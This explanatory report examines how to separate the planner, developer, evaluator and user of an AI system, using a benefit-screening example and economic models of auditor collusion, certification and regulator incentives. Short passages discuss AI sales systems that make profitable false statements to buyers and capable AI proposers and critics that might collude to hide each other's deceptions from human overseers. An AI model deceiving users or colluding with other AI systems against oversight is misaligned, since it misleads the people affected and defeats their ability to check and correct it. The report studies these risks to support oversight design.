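# Separating the planner, evaluator and user of an AI system, and when independent evaluators can be trusted

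## The three roles and who holds them

Putting an AI system to work involves a party that decides to use it, a party that tests it, and people affected by the results. Separating the roles means keeping these parties apart, so that whoever wants the system does not also judge it. Governments have long required a similar separation in business, where an outside auditor must check a company's accounts. With AI, the practice is new and inconsistent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, reports that evaluators generally work under confidential contracts which they negotiate case by case with the developer, and that the public sometimes never learns who the evaluator was.

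The *planner*, often a government, decides what an AI system is for and whether it goes into service. The *evaluator* tests the system and reports what it found. A *user* is a person who relies on the system or is subject to its decisions, whether or not that person chose it. A fourth party, the *developer*, is the company or team that builds the system or the model inside it.

Suppose a state agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year and wants an AI system to screen them. A software company offers one that runs on a larger firm's language model. The agency is the planner, and both companies are developers. The claimants and the caseworkers who read the system's recommendations are all users, though the caseworkers have much less at stake. If the system wrongly refuses 2% of all claims, it harms 2,000 people a year.

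The agency decides what the system is for and when it starts. It knows benefit law and its own caseload, but it may have little idea how the software reaches a recommendation. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that agencies need staff who can procure a system, test it before use, monitor it afterwards, and judge when to change or retire it. An agency without such staff depends on what the seller says. It risks losing public money, being sued and causing a scandal.

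The developer decides how the system works, knows most about its weak points, and stands to lose a sale. The evaluator chooses the tests and writes the report. It knows what it learns from its tests and whatever else the other parties agree to show it, and it stands to lose its reputation and its next contract. The claimant decides almost nothing, but she may be the only person who knows that a refusal is wrong, and a wrong refusal leaves her unable to pay the rent.

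The planner's goals also shape the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to decide what they are evaluating for before they run any tests. In its example of hiring software, one employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, and another about filtering out weak ones. Goals matter in the same way when a system decides benefit claims. Suppose that in 100,000 claims, one system makes 2,000 wrong refusals and 1,000 wrong approvals, while another makes 500 wrong refusals and 2,500 wrong approvals. Both are 97% accurate. An agency under orders to cut spending might prefer the first, but an evaluator who reports only accuracy will not show that it wrongly refuses 1,500 more claims than the second.

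### Two common arrangements

In one arrangement, a government deploys a system on its own citizens, as with the benefit agency, whose claimants cannot take their claims to a competitor. US federal policy of April 2025 shows how closely the roles can be combined in this arrangement. According to the White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025), each agency's Chief AI Officer was to act as a "change agent" and AI advocate, and also to mitigate the risks of higher-impact systems. The underlying memorandum required agencies to test such systems before deployment. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, an agency without access to the code, model or data could query the system itself, or give its test data to the vendor and receive the results, in which case the developer tests its own product. The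 memorandum did call for an independent review by someone who had no part in developing the AI, but that person could work for the same agency.

In the other arrangement, a government sets safety goals for systems that companies deploy. This splits the planner's job between them. The government decides how much risk is tolerable, and the company decides what to launch within those limits. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is the best-known example. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in it, including the provider, who is close to what this report calls the developer, and the deployer, who uses a system under its own authority. Under the definitions on the website of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, a public authority can be either. A benefit agency that commissions a screening system and puts it into service under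 its own name is therefore both provider and deployer. The Act's evaluator is the "conformity assessment body", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a body that carries out third-party testing, certification and inspection. Some American proposals would have a state license private evaluators, called independent verification organizations, to do similar work.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes between the user as a consumer, who can turn to other products, and the user as a citizen, who has guaranteed rights, including a right to dissent. Private certification may be enough for the consumer, but the citizen needs a public accreditation that puts legal protections first in every use of the system.

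A single system can fall under both arrangements. The language model inside the benefit software may already have passed an outside audit that another government required of its maker. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats such audits as necessary groundwork but adds that high-risk settings need their own assessments. For example, testing whether the model helps with cyberattacks doesn't show how the finished product handles a claimant with irregular earnings.

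### Who may hold the evaluator role

| Who evaluates | In the benefit case | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The software company tests its own product | Full access and the most knowledge | A good result wins the sale |
| The planner | Agency staff run the tests | They know the law and the caseload | The agency may already have promised the system to its minister |
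| A firm that the planner or developer hires | A testing company works under contract | Specialist skill | The firm hopes for more work from the party that pays it |
| A firm that someone else assigns | A state audit office picks the firm | Neither side can pick a lenient tester | Somebody must run the assignment and find the money |
| A government institute | A national AI testing body takes the case | Public funds and technical staff | It may answer to the same ministers as the agency |
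| A group that charities fund | A non-profit tests the system | No client to please | Unsteady money, and access only by permission |

A *third-party evaluator* is neither part of nor controlled by the planner or the developer. The first two rows fall outside that definition. A government institute meets it only if the agency does not control the institute.

Developers are the first to test the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate" to confirm their own claims or supplement their expertise. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes a keynote by Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing non-profit Humane Intelligence, in which she said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that two government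 institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues in pre-deployment tests and that developers addressed them before release. Charities pay for some of the remaining work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls that support unpredictable and insufficient, and suggests a common fund paid into by the leading AI companies.

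The evaluator's role can also be divided. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates generating facts from analysing evidence. The UK institute's tests for dangerous capabilities generate facts. When the research group METR reviewed the AI company Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it analysed evidence that Anthropic had produced. Shlegeris thinks the two tasks need different enough skills that it is not obvious any one organisation should do both. For the benefit agency, this could mean that one firm runs several thousand old claims through the software, and another reads all the evidence the agency has collected and judges whether that evidence supports a launch.

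### The principal-agent problem

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has its own aims and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. A homeowner who cannot judge roofing has this problem with a roofer. In the benefit case, the problem occurs several times. Claimants rely on the agency to run a fair scheme, and the agency relies on the software company to build what it promised. If the agency hires a testing firm to check the company, it gets some information, but it also now relies on another agent whose diligence it cannot easily judge.

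*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) builds this into a formal model with users, AI creators and regulators. Creators may cut corners on safety, so the government delegates enforcement to regulators. But the regulators seek their own profit, and they save money by doing little. Users in this model, unlike benefit claimants, can choose whether to trust a system and hence whether to use it, which gives them some influence over everyone else.

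The AI system can itself fill the agent's role. It has no intentions, but it acts on behalf of an authority and its outputs have consequences for citizens. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) takes this view and tests how people respond to short written scenarios of public services with and without AI. Some scenarios raised the worry that citizens cannot assess the system, and others that the state comes to depend on it or that decisions become hard to contest. A favourable description, which stressed efficiency in routine tasks, increased trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. An agency that surveys its claimants only about trust could therefore miss this loss of control.

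### Independence, competence and authority

An evaluator's independence, competence and authority are separate properties, though people often call an evaluator "independent" when they mean that it is competent or has authority. *Independence* is freedom from money, ties or pressure that would favor one finding over another. Competence is the ability to test well. Authority is the power to stop a deployment. A university statistician with no connection to the agency may be independent but know nothing about benefit law. The software company's engineers are competent but not independent. The agency's director can halt the launch but may be unable to understand the test report.

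Independence and competence can conflict. Many of the people who understand the most capable AI systems own shares in the companies that make them. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the concern that excluding them all would leave too few qualified auditors. It proposes that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, while other team members may hold some if they disclose it. That seems a reasonable compromise in a field this small, though it leaves people with a financial interest doing part of the work. Evaluating a benefit-screening system takes expertise that is easier to find, so the agency has less excuse for accepting the same ties.

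On authority, the most explicit scheme comes from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*. They divide governance among producers of evidence, who build and log the system, verifiers, who check that evidence, and adjudicators, who decide. Their rule is to take a decision D only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

where E is the available evidence, Conf(D | E) is a number between 0 and 1 for how well that evidence warrants the decision, and τ(D) is a threshold. The adjudicators set the threshold in advance, and set it higher where mistakes would cost more. Accuracy alone does not fix the left-hand side. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system, each with 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout and records every case in which a doctor overrules it. The other has only the accuracy figure. The first can defend its decision to deploy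 and the second cannot.

If the agency's director follows this rule and writes down before testing that more than 500 wrong refusals a year is unacceptable, a finding of 2,000 leaves little to argue about. Srivastava and Sah say their scheme is conceptual, and nobody has yet checked it against the outcomes of real decisions. It also draws its verifiers from in-house functions such as internal audit and finance. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers internal audit alone too close to the company to give credible assurance. Separating testing from deciding therefore does not by itself make the tester independent.

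### Earlier divisions of roles

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) separates the roles to deal with AI systems that make false statements because doing so is profitable. A sales system, for instance, might choose whichever statement is most likely to close the deal. A developer builds the system, a principal has it act on their behalf, and a user hears what it says. Here the principal is the seller and the user is the buyer, so a system that serves the seller faithfully may still deceive the buyer. One evaluator, a certification body, tests the system before deployment. Another, an adjudication body, rules afterwards on challenged statements. It asks whether an AI system of the day should have recognised the statement as unacceptably likely to be false, and it does not have to prove intent or trace the damage.

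The proposal aimed to give users good grounds for believing what an AI system tells them. For the benefit agency, the second evaluation is the useful part. A certificate before launch can rest on average performance, but adjudication lets a claimant start an inquiry into a single refusal. Evans and colleagues also warned that political interests might take over the bodies they proposed for judging truth and use them for censorship or propaganda. This is *capture*, in which an evaluator or regulator serves those it should be checking. As partial protection, they wanted evaluators to hear evidence from the developer's side, publish much of their reasoning and treat many judgements as provisional.

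The researcher Eric Drexler had a different aim with his open agency model: to get useful work out of very capable AI systems without having to trust any one of them. He separates planning from acting, which much of the writing on AI safety treats as the work of a single agent. Several AI models propose plans, other models criticise them, and humans use the criticisms to choose among the plans. Further systems then carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps, each with a budget and a deadline, and the humans revise the plan as results come in. Bad proposals can be rejected at the criticism stage, and the bounds on each step limit the damage if it goes wrong. Drexler specifies the roles but not what fills them, so copies of a single AI model could in principle fill several.

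One critic doubted that a planner who only accepts or rejects finished proposals has much influence on their content. Picking one plan out of four billion conveys only 32 bits of information about what the planner wants, while the plan itself may run to thousands of bytes. On this view, feedback during drafting would give the planner more influence. An agency that buys screening software from a catalogue has similarly little influence on its design.

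The more serious objection is that the systems might collude. If the systems that propose and the systems that criticise are all far more capable than their overseers, and all would do better by cooperating with one another, it is rash to assume that they will expose each other's deceptions. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler restates an older reply. Collusion is easy among a few similar actors who communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. It is harder when there are many actors with different knowledge and purposes, when information passes only through narrow channels, and when a single defector can spoil the scheme. Designers of AI systems can choose those conditions. The reply shows that some arrangements could resist collusion, but not that any particular one does. Some who find it convincing still expect two very capable systems to collude, and think that preventing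 this takes a large and carefully designed ensemble.

The same test applies to human evaluators. Two testing firms whose staff trained together, and who deal with the same software company on every state contract, nearly fit Drexler's description of actors who can easily collude.

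## What each party gains from an honest or a favourable test

An evaluator's choice to collude, cut corners or report honestly depends partly on what it gains from each option. The planner and the developer also have their own stakes in the result.

Suppose the benefit agency has told its minister that the screening software will save $10 million a year. A favourable report lets the savings begin. An adverse finding, meaning a reported result that shows a significant hazard or failure, delays them and means an awkward meeting with the minister. Wrongly refused claims would also harm the agency, but only later, perhaps under another director, and only if somebody traces them to the software. The agency still has good reason to want an honest test if it expects lawsuits, because errors are cheaper to fix before launch, but it has much less reason if it expects no scrutiny.

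The software company wants the sale, and an honest test helps it only if its product is good. The testing firm earns the same fee whatever it reports, so it gains nothing on this job by lying, but it may be tempted to lie to win the next one.

The claimant gains the most from an honest test but is the least able to get one. When the software refuses her claim, she doesn't learn whether a careful caseworker would have approved it. This makes the decision what economists call a credence good, something whose quality people often cannot judge even after using it. If she can't tell that a decision was wrong, she can't demand compensation or warn others. It also wouldn't make sense for her to pay for a test herself. If 2,000 out of 100,000 claimants each lose $3,000 a year to a wrong refusal, the total loss is $6 million, but the average is only $60 per claimant. A $200,000 test would be well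 worth the money for the claimants as a group, but no single claimant would have reason to buy it.

### When honesty pays

Suppose the testing firm finds that the software wrongly refuses 2% of claims. It can report the figure, or it can soften it. If it reports the figure, the chance that it loses the client rises by r. It was hoping for N more jobs from this client, each with a profit of π, so honesty costs it r × N × π on average. If it softens the figure, somebody detects the bias with probability d, and the firm then loses an amount L in fines, damages and other business. A firm that cares only about money therefore reports honestly if

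d × L ≥ r × N × π

If r is 0.5, N is 5 and π is $100,000, honesty costs the firm $250,000 on average. Honesty then pays only if L reaches $5 million when the chance of detection is 5%, or $1.25 million when it is 20%.

A small testing firm may not have $5 million to lose. If the whole firm is worth $1 million, a fine above that amount adds no deterrent, and d has to reach 25% before honesty pays. One way to raise d is a *backcheck*, in which someone else repeats part of an evaluation unannounced.

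The loss L can come from damage to the firm's reputation instead of a fine. Suppose the firm has M other clients, each worth as much as this one, and all of them leave if they learn of the bias. Then L is M × N × π, and the condition simplifies to M ≥ r/d. To meet it, the firm needs ten other clients if the chance of detection is 5%, and three if it is 20%. The profit per job cancels out, so higher fees across the whole trade would not make the firm more honest. A firm with many clients has more reason to be honest than one that depends on a single agency. But M includes only clients who want an honest tester, because a software company hoping for leniency won't leave a firm for being lenient.

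If the client cannot drop the evaluator, r is zero and almost any chance of detection is enough to deter a dishonest report. For this reason, factories in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat could not choose their own pollution auditors. Setting r to zero removes one motive for shading a report, but it gives the evaluator no motive to work hard, and the evaluator may still hope for a job with the company it tests.

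These figures are invented, and d would be hard to estimate in practice because nobody can count the biased reports that went undetected. The condition also leaves out conscience, which makes many people honest even when honesty leaves them worse off. It is useful for showing which quantities a planner can change.

### Evaluator shopping

A client can obtain a misleading report even when every evaluator is honest, by trying several evaluators and using the one that gives the best result. This is called *evaluator shopping*, and it works because tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose an unsafe system passes any single test 10% of the time. The chance that it fails five independent tests is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it passes at least one 41% of the time. With ten tests, the chance that it passes at least one is 65%.

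Shopping for a favourable test makes a certificate less informative. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and that safe systems pass a test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%. If every developer gets one attempt, 10% of the systems that pass are unsafe. If every developer gets up to five independent attempts, 29% are, and readers can't tell from a certificate how many attempts the developer made.

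The arithmetic holds only if the tests err independently. Evaluators who rely on the same public test questions will tend to miss the same faults, so extra attempts gain the developer less. But evaluators differ in strictness, and a developer who knows which one is lenient needs only one attempt. As long as failures stay confidential, a developer can start with the strictest evaluator, whose approval is worth most, then try more lenient ones until one approves, much as bond issuers have shopped for credit ratings.

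Publishing every attempt removes most of the advantage. *Trust AI Regulation?* recommends that governments register AI models, so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system, and that evaluators register their experiments before running them. Under the assumptions above, an unsafe system gets exactly one pass in five tests about 33% of the time, while a safe system does so less than once in 2,000 times. An agency that had to disclose all five results would therefore have trouble presenting the one pass as evidence of safety.

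### Collusion between the evaluator and the developer

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; published in a journal in 1986) analyses what happens when an inspector and the party being inspected strike a private deal. Its model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent. Only the agent produces anything, while the supervisor collects information about the agent's work that the principal cannot get alone.

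In the benefit case, the agency is the principal, the testing firm is the supervisor and the software company is the agent. The roles can also shift up a level, as in one of Tirole's examples, where a voter relies on a government to supervise a regulated firm.

If the principal can see every payment, it can pay the supervisor a flat wage and learn everything the supervisor knows, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. To show how hidden payments change this, Tirole imagines a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer who inspects a sample. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived. If the principal cuts pay whenever the engineer reports faults, reporting them honestly costs the worker and the engineer money between them. They do better to agree on whichever report brings in the most money and split the gain. In this extreme case the engineer's reports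 are worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer.

Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be something other than money. For instance, the software company could recommend the testing firm to its other customers.

Preventing collusion costs the principal money. In the published version of the model, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it, so the principal can prevent collusion by paying the supervisor at least as much for hard evidence as the agent's bribe for suppressing it would be worth. Suppose the software company gains $800,000 from a clean report, and each dollar it spends on favours is worth only 50 cents to the testing firm. The agency must then offer at least $400,000 for a documented adverse finding. If one test in four produces such a finding, this adds $100,000 to the average cost of a test. A testing firm that dislikes uncertain income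 will want still more. The agency could instead make less of the company's payment depend on the test, which shrinks the bribe but also weakens the company's reason to build good software.

The principal can discourage collusion more cheaply if it can later observe something that correlates with quality. The agency could tie part of the testing firm's fee to the number of refusals overturned on appeal in the first year, so that the firm shares the loss from a fault it concealed. Tirole also argues that long relationships make collusion easier to sustain, and uses this to explain why organisations hire outside consultants and rotate civil servants. An agency that frequently changes testers gives up some knowledge of the software. Tirole's direct evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. The sociologist Michel Crozier found that foremen in a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly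 mostly sided with their workers, and that managers struggled to learn from them what was happening on the shop floor.

A supervisor can collude with the agent without misreporting anything. A testing firm, for example, could quietly agree to leave out claimants with irregular earnings and still write a report with no false statements. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) also consider this kind of deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. They find that the principal can ignore the possibility when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. It is harder to ignore when each test takes weeks of expert work.

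### How little a certifier may reveal

An evaluator also chooses how much to publish. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) found that, in a certain class of markets, a certifier with no competitors earns most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. The certifier can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

The analysis depends on the following assumptions. The seller knows the product's quality and cannot change it. Buyers don't know the quality and pay what they expect the product to be worth. The certifier measures quality without error and announces in advance what it will charge and disclose.

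Suppose the values buyers place on products are spread evenly from $0 to $100. The certifier says only that it has tested a product, and every seller buys a certificate. Certified products then sell for the average, $50. Because every seller is supposed to have a certificate, buyers assume the worst about a product without one. Sellers will therefore pay almost $50 to be certified, and the certifier earns nearly that much per product. If it published exact values instead, its best fee would be $25, only the better half of the products would come for testing, and it would earn $12.50 for each product on the market. If some products are worth less than nothing, the certifier will set a minimal standard to screen them out, because they drag down the price of everything it certifies.

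The assumptions only partly fit AI systems. A software company may not know how often its product errs on this agency's claims, in which case a test gives everyone new information. Developers can also improve their systems, and according to *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), when producers choose their own quality, a certifier has to reveal information to give them a reason to invest in quality. The paper also points out that a certifier who reveals almost nothing is hard to corrupt, because there is nothing worth bribing it for. A more informative report therefore needs stronger protection against collusion.

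Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This result assumes that certifiers make no errors and that buyers know what each certifier has promised to disclose. It is consistent with the arithmetic of shopping, because shopping depends on errors and on failed tests that buyers never see. A planner who wants the benefits of competition among evaluators has to make failed tests public.

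It also isn't obvious that the buyer should pay. Stahl and Strausz (2017) find that certifiers have a perverse incentive to obstruct transparency when buyers pay them, but not when sellers do. When sellers buy the certificates, a buyer can infer from a missing one that the seller probably has something to hide. She can't infer this if the certificate is missing because she chose not to pay for a test. This is a good reason to have developers pay, though it requires somebody to notice the missing certificate and be free to walk away.

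Pass marks are common. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that issue pass/fail labels to participating firms, such as the product-safety certifier Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact results confidential. For energy use, the voluntary American "Energy Star" label shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory "EnergyGuide" label gives the exact consumption and expected cost. A coarse grade may have an innocent purpose, such as persuading more sellers to take part. But the benefit agency does not need to persuade sellers, because it can make the test a condition of sale. It can also require in the contract that the evaluator report the rate of wrong refusals for each type of claim.

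### Why a regulator would do its job

So far users have had no influence on the evaluator, but in the *Trust AI Regulation?* game they have some influence on the regulator. That regulator can be a private audit firm, so the results are also relevant to evaluators.

In each round of the game, a user decides whether to adopt an AI system, its creator decides whether to build it safely, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. In one set of simulations, adoption is worth 4 to the creator and to the regulator. A safe system is worth 4 to the user, while an unsafe one is worth only a fraction ε of that, with ε negative if the system does harm. Building safely reduces the creator's payoff by 0.5, and enforcing the rules reduces the regulator's by 0.5. If the regulator catches a creator building unsafely, the creator loses 1.5 and the regulator loses another 0.5 by imposing the punishment.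 When the user adopts the system, the payoffs are as follows.

| Creator | Regulator | User gets | Creator gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, nobody gains anything, and safe building and enforcement still reduce payoffs by 0.5 each. Each player tends to copy others in the same role who are doing better, which doesn't require calculation. The model shows how the mix of behaviour changes over time.

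The last column shows that a regulator earns more by doing nothing, whichever creator it meets. Regulators therefore stop enforcing the rules, and creators then stop building safe systems. A heavier fine doesn't help, because no regulator imposes it. Users end up adopting unsafe systems if these are still of some use, and adopting nothing if they are harmful.

One remedy is to reward regulators for each unsafe creator they catch. The reward must exceed 1 to cover the cost of enforcing and punishing. Even then, the system can cycle. Regulators enforce and creators become safe, but then regulators have nobody left to catch and stop enforcing, so unsafe creators return. With a reward of 2 and every user adopting, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of creators are unsafe.

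The other remedy is selective trust, where users see the regulator's record and adopt a system only if its regulator enforces the rules. When enforcement costs 0.5, a regulator facing a safe creator then earns 3.5 by enforcing and nothing by being idle, so it has a reason to keep working even when no creator is breaking the rules. This remedy worked in the simulations at that cost but failed at a cost of 5, because the regulator would then lose 1 by enforcing against a safe creator.

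Selective trust makes a regulator's future income depend on doing its job, whereas a client who drops an honest tester penalises it for doing so. Benefit claimants cannot press regulators to do their job in this way, because they cannot opt out of the system. A legislature could do it for them by funding testers according to their record.

The game takes for granted that users know which regulators are diligent. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators, such as journalists, who can investigate or guess. In the version where they investigate developers, they do better by investigating if

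y × p × (b + w) > c

where y is the share of users who follow their advice, p the chance that a guess is wrong, b the reputational gain from being right, w the loss from being wrong, and c the cost of investigating. If everyone listens, p is 0.5, and b and w are both 1, then the left side is 1. Commentators will investigate at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5. When little reputation is at stake, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases. If commentators do report accurately on developers, creators in the model build safely even without an active regulator.

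Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model trust as something that develops over repeated dealings, where trusting a system means checking it less often. They find that safe and widely used AI is a stable outcome when the penalty for unsafe building exceeds the cost of safety and checks cost little enough for users to make them at least occasionally. In one set of runs, where a safe system was worth 4 to the user, creators soon all built safely when checks cost little. Safety rose and fell in cycles when each check cost 0.5, and collapsed when each cost 1. The penalty in these runs was only 0.1, against a safety cost of 0.5, so creators built safely mainly because checks cost little. For the benefit agency, publishing an error rate would make checking easy, because a claimants' adviser can read it in ten minutes.

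*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from games in which two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, played users, creators and regulators. In single-round games, selective trust made the GPT-4o players more trusting and more compliant. It had the opposite effect with Mistral Large, and players in all three roles tended to stop cooperating. Over ten rounds, users who could see the regulator's reputation mostly did not trust. Both models are now old, and language models playing regulators are weak evidence about real ones. Still, the result suggests that selective trust may fail when players start with a low opinion of regulators.

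None of the payoffs in these games are based on data from real regulators. The games are most useful for identifying arrangements that defeat their own purpose, such as paying a regulator the same whether or not it enforces.

### Evaluators who fail safe systems

An evaluator may also have reason to find hazards that aren't there. Suppose it loses $5 million in fines and reputation if it passes an unsafe system, and $250,000 if it fails a safe one. It minimises its expected loss by failing any system it thinks has more than a 4.8% chance of being unsafe. If nobody blames it for false alarms, it does best to fail any system it has the slightest doubt about.

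A needless delay also harms users. If safe software would have cut the average wait for a decision from eight weeks to three, delaying it by a year makes 100,000 claimants wait an average of five weeks longer. In a related case in *Trust AI Regulation?*, users adopt less AI when enforcement is expensive and they insist on it, even where an unsafe system would still have done them some good.

Money, like blame, can give an evaluator a reason to overstate hazards. An evaluator that raises funds by finding hazards, or is paid for each one, earns less when systems are safe. The 2024 game and Tirole's model both avoid this problem by assuming that the regulators and supervisors they reward cannot invent faults. A real evaluator has more discretion. It must decide whether a slightly higher refusal rate among part-time workers is a significant hazard or noise, and the reward gives it a reason to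 choose hazard.

False alarms are also harder to detect than missed hazards, because a safe system that never goes into service leaves no record of the good decisions it would have made. An unsafe system in service makes wrong refusals that people can find. Suppose a reported hazard brings an evaluator $200,000 in new funding, and a false alarm has a 2% chance of being exposed. Exposure would have to cost the evaluator more than $10 million to make a false alarm unprofitable.

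The direction of the bias therefore depends on who pays the evaluator and who would blame it. A firm that needs repeat business from developers is more likely to be lenient. A public institute whose minister will answer for any disaster, or a charity whose donors worry about AI, is more likely to be severe. An agency that suspects a false alarm can run the rejected software on old claims, without using it to decide any, and compare its recommendations with the final decisions after appeal. If the evaluator predicted 2,000 wrong refusals a year and the comparison suggests 100, the agency has evidence of an overestimate that it would otherwise never have seen.

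## Deciding which roles a government may combine

Before the benefit agency can instruct an evaluator, it has to decide how separate the evaluator should be from the agency. It can have its own staff test the screening software, ask another public body to do it, or use an evaluator outside government.

When a government department tests its own claims software, its staff can see every claim without a data-sharing agreement and can report a fault to the developer the same afternoon. But a tester who finds that the software wrongly refuses 2% of claims has to tell the director, who has promised the minister savings and will be embarrassed by the finding.

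Another public body, such as a state audit office, has made no such promise and may already have the right to see confidential files. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a government could assess the most capable AI models faster and more independently than a private testing industry built from scratch, because only about five companies make such models. Benefit software has many more sellers and buyers, though one audit office could still serve every agency in a state.

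The policy writer Anton Leicht favors outside evaluators. He argues that the US government lacks the skilled people, that its departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, and that the losing department's expertise may be wasted. Outside evaluators can work for whichever department wins, and they put some distance between officials and the companies being inspected. Leicht is writing about evaluators who would work inside the leading AI companies, but the shortage of talent matters less for benefit software. He concedes that outside evaluators may grow too close to the companies, so the government needs some experts of its own to oversee them. An agency that uses outside evaluators because it has no expertise will have trouble judging whether their tests are good.

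The agency can also have different groups develop and run the tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes developing a test from conducting it, though it notes that the boundary can blur. It proposes choosing who develops each test by which organisations are capable and suitable. For instance, experienced caseworkers could write the difficult test claims, and an outside firm could run them and report the results.

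Separating the roles has drawbacks. An outside evaluator may need weeks to learn what any caseworker knows about seasonal earnings, and each month of delay costs the agency about $830,000 in savings if the software is sound. Both teams may check the same old claims by hand. When something goes wrong, the agency can point to the evaluator's report, and the evaluator can reply that the agency changed the settings afterwards.

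### When a second approval is worth having

Even honest testers make mistakes, so a second opinion can be useful when nobody has a motive to lie. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, applies a result from the economists Raj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. Suppose a share ν of proposed systems is good. A good system brings a benefit W and a bad one does harm V. Each tester approves a bad system with probability p₁ and rejects a good one with probability p₂. Requiring both testers to approve is better than letting either of them approve if

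(1 − ν) × p₁(1 − p₁) × V > ν × p₂(1 − p₂) × W

The same condition determines whether a second tester with a veto is better than one tester alone. If both error rates are 10%, a single tester lets through 10% of bad systems and rejects 10% of good ones. Two testers let through 1% of bad systems and reject 19% of good ones. If half of all proposed systems are good, the second veto is worth having only when the harm from a bad system is greater than the benefit from a good one. If four in five are good, the harm must be more than four times the benefit.

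A good system saves the benefit agency $10 million a year, and a bad one costs claimants $6 million in wrong refusals. If half of the systems are good and a dollar counts the same whoever loses it, the second veto isn't worth having. But a dollar matters more to somebody who can't pay the rent than to the state budget. If the agency counts a claimant's dollar double, the harm counts as $12 million and the second veto becomes worthwhile.

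As with evaluator shopping, the calculation is correct only if the testers' errors are independent. If both testers use the same 5,000 old claims, the second test will mostly add delay.

### Splitting regulators

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) finds that when regulators may be open to private deals with the firm they regulate, splitting the work among several regulators can protect against capture, because each has less discretion to abuse.

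A testing firm is harder to corrupt when another firm might also report a fault. As a simplified example, suppose again that the software company gains $800,000 if no fault comes to light. If a single firm does all the testing, its silence is worth $800,000 to the company. Now suppose that one firm tests ordinary claims, another tests claims with irregular earnings, and each finds enough to expose the fault. If the company thinks there is an even chance that the second firm will report it, the first firm's silence is worth only $400,000. The company will then offer less for that silence, and the agency can outbid the offer with a smaller payment.

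The result depends on the regulators not colluding. In his later review, Laffont calls this assumption the major weakness of the whole line of argument, including his own work. If the regulators collude perfectly, they act as one regulator and the government gains nothing by separating them. A government can make collusion harder by giving the regulators different information, so that neither knows what the other could reveal. It should avoid having two bodies inspect each other, because each can then easily reward the other's leniency.

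Laffont tentatively advised developing countries, where skilled regulators were scarce, to begin with centralised regulation and simple rules, train people, and separate the functions later. Countries short of AI testers face a similar choice. Two evaluation bodies with six competent people each may do worse than one with twelve, though the single body will need closer oversight.

### Paying people to argue each side

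Another way to divide the work is to have one team look for reasons to launch the system and another for reasons to reject it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) develops the theory behind this, and *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) contains an earlier version. The theory assumes that the government can base a tester's reward only on the final decision, because it is hard to specify in advance what would count as good evidence.

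Suppose the agency will launch the software if it has only evidence in favour, reject it if it has only evidence against, and continue a small pilot if it has both or neither. Looking for one kind of evidence costs a tester $50,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. A single tester who is rewarded for either a launch or a rejection has a 60% chance of the reward after looking for one kind. Looking for both lowers the chance to 48%, because the agency continues the pilot if the tester finds both. The tester therefore stops after one search rather than spend another $50,000 to make the reward less likely. In Tirole's model, when the chance of success is above one half, no set of rewards based only on the decision will make a single tester look for both.

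Two advocates solve the problem. Each wins the prize if it finds evidence and the other doesn't, which happens 24% of the time, so a prize of about $208,000 just covers its $50,000 search on average. If the agency could instead pay about $83,000 for each piece of evidence, it would need only one tester.

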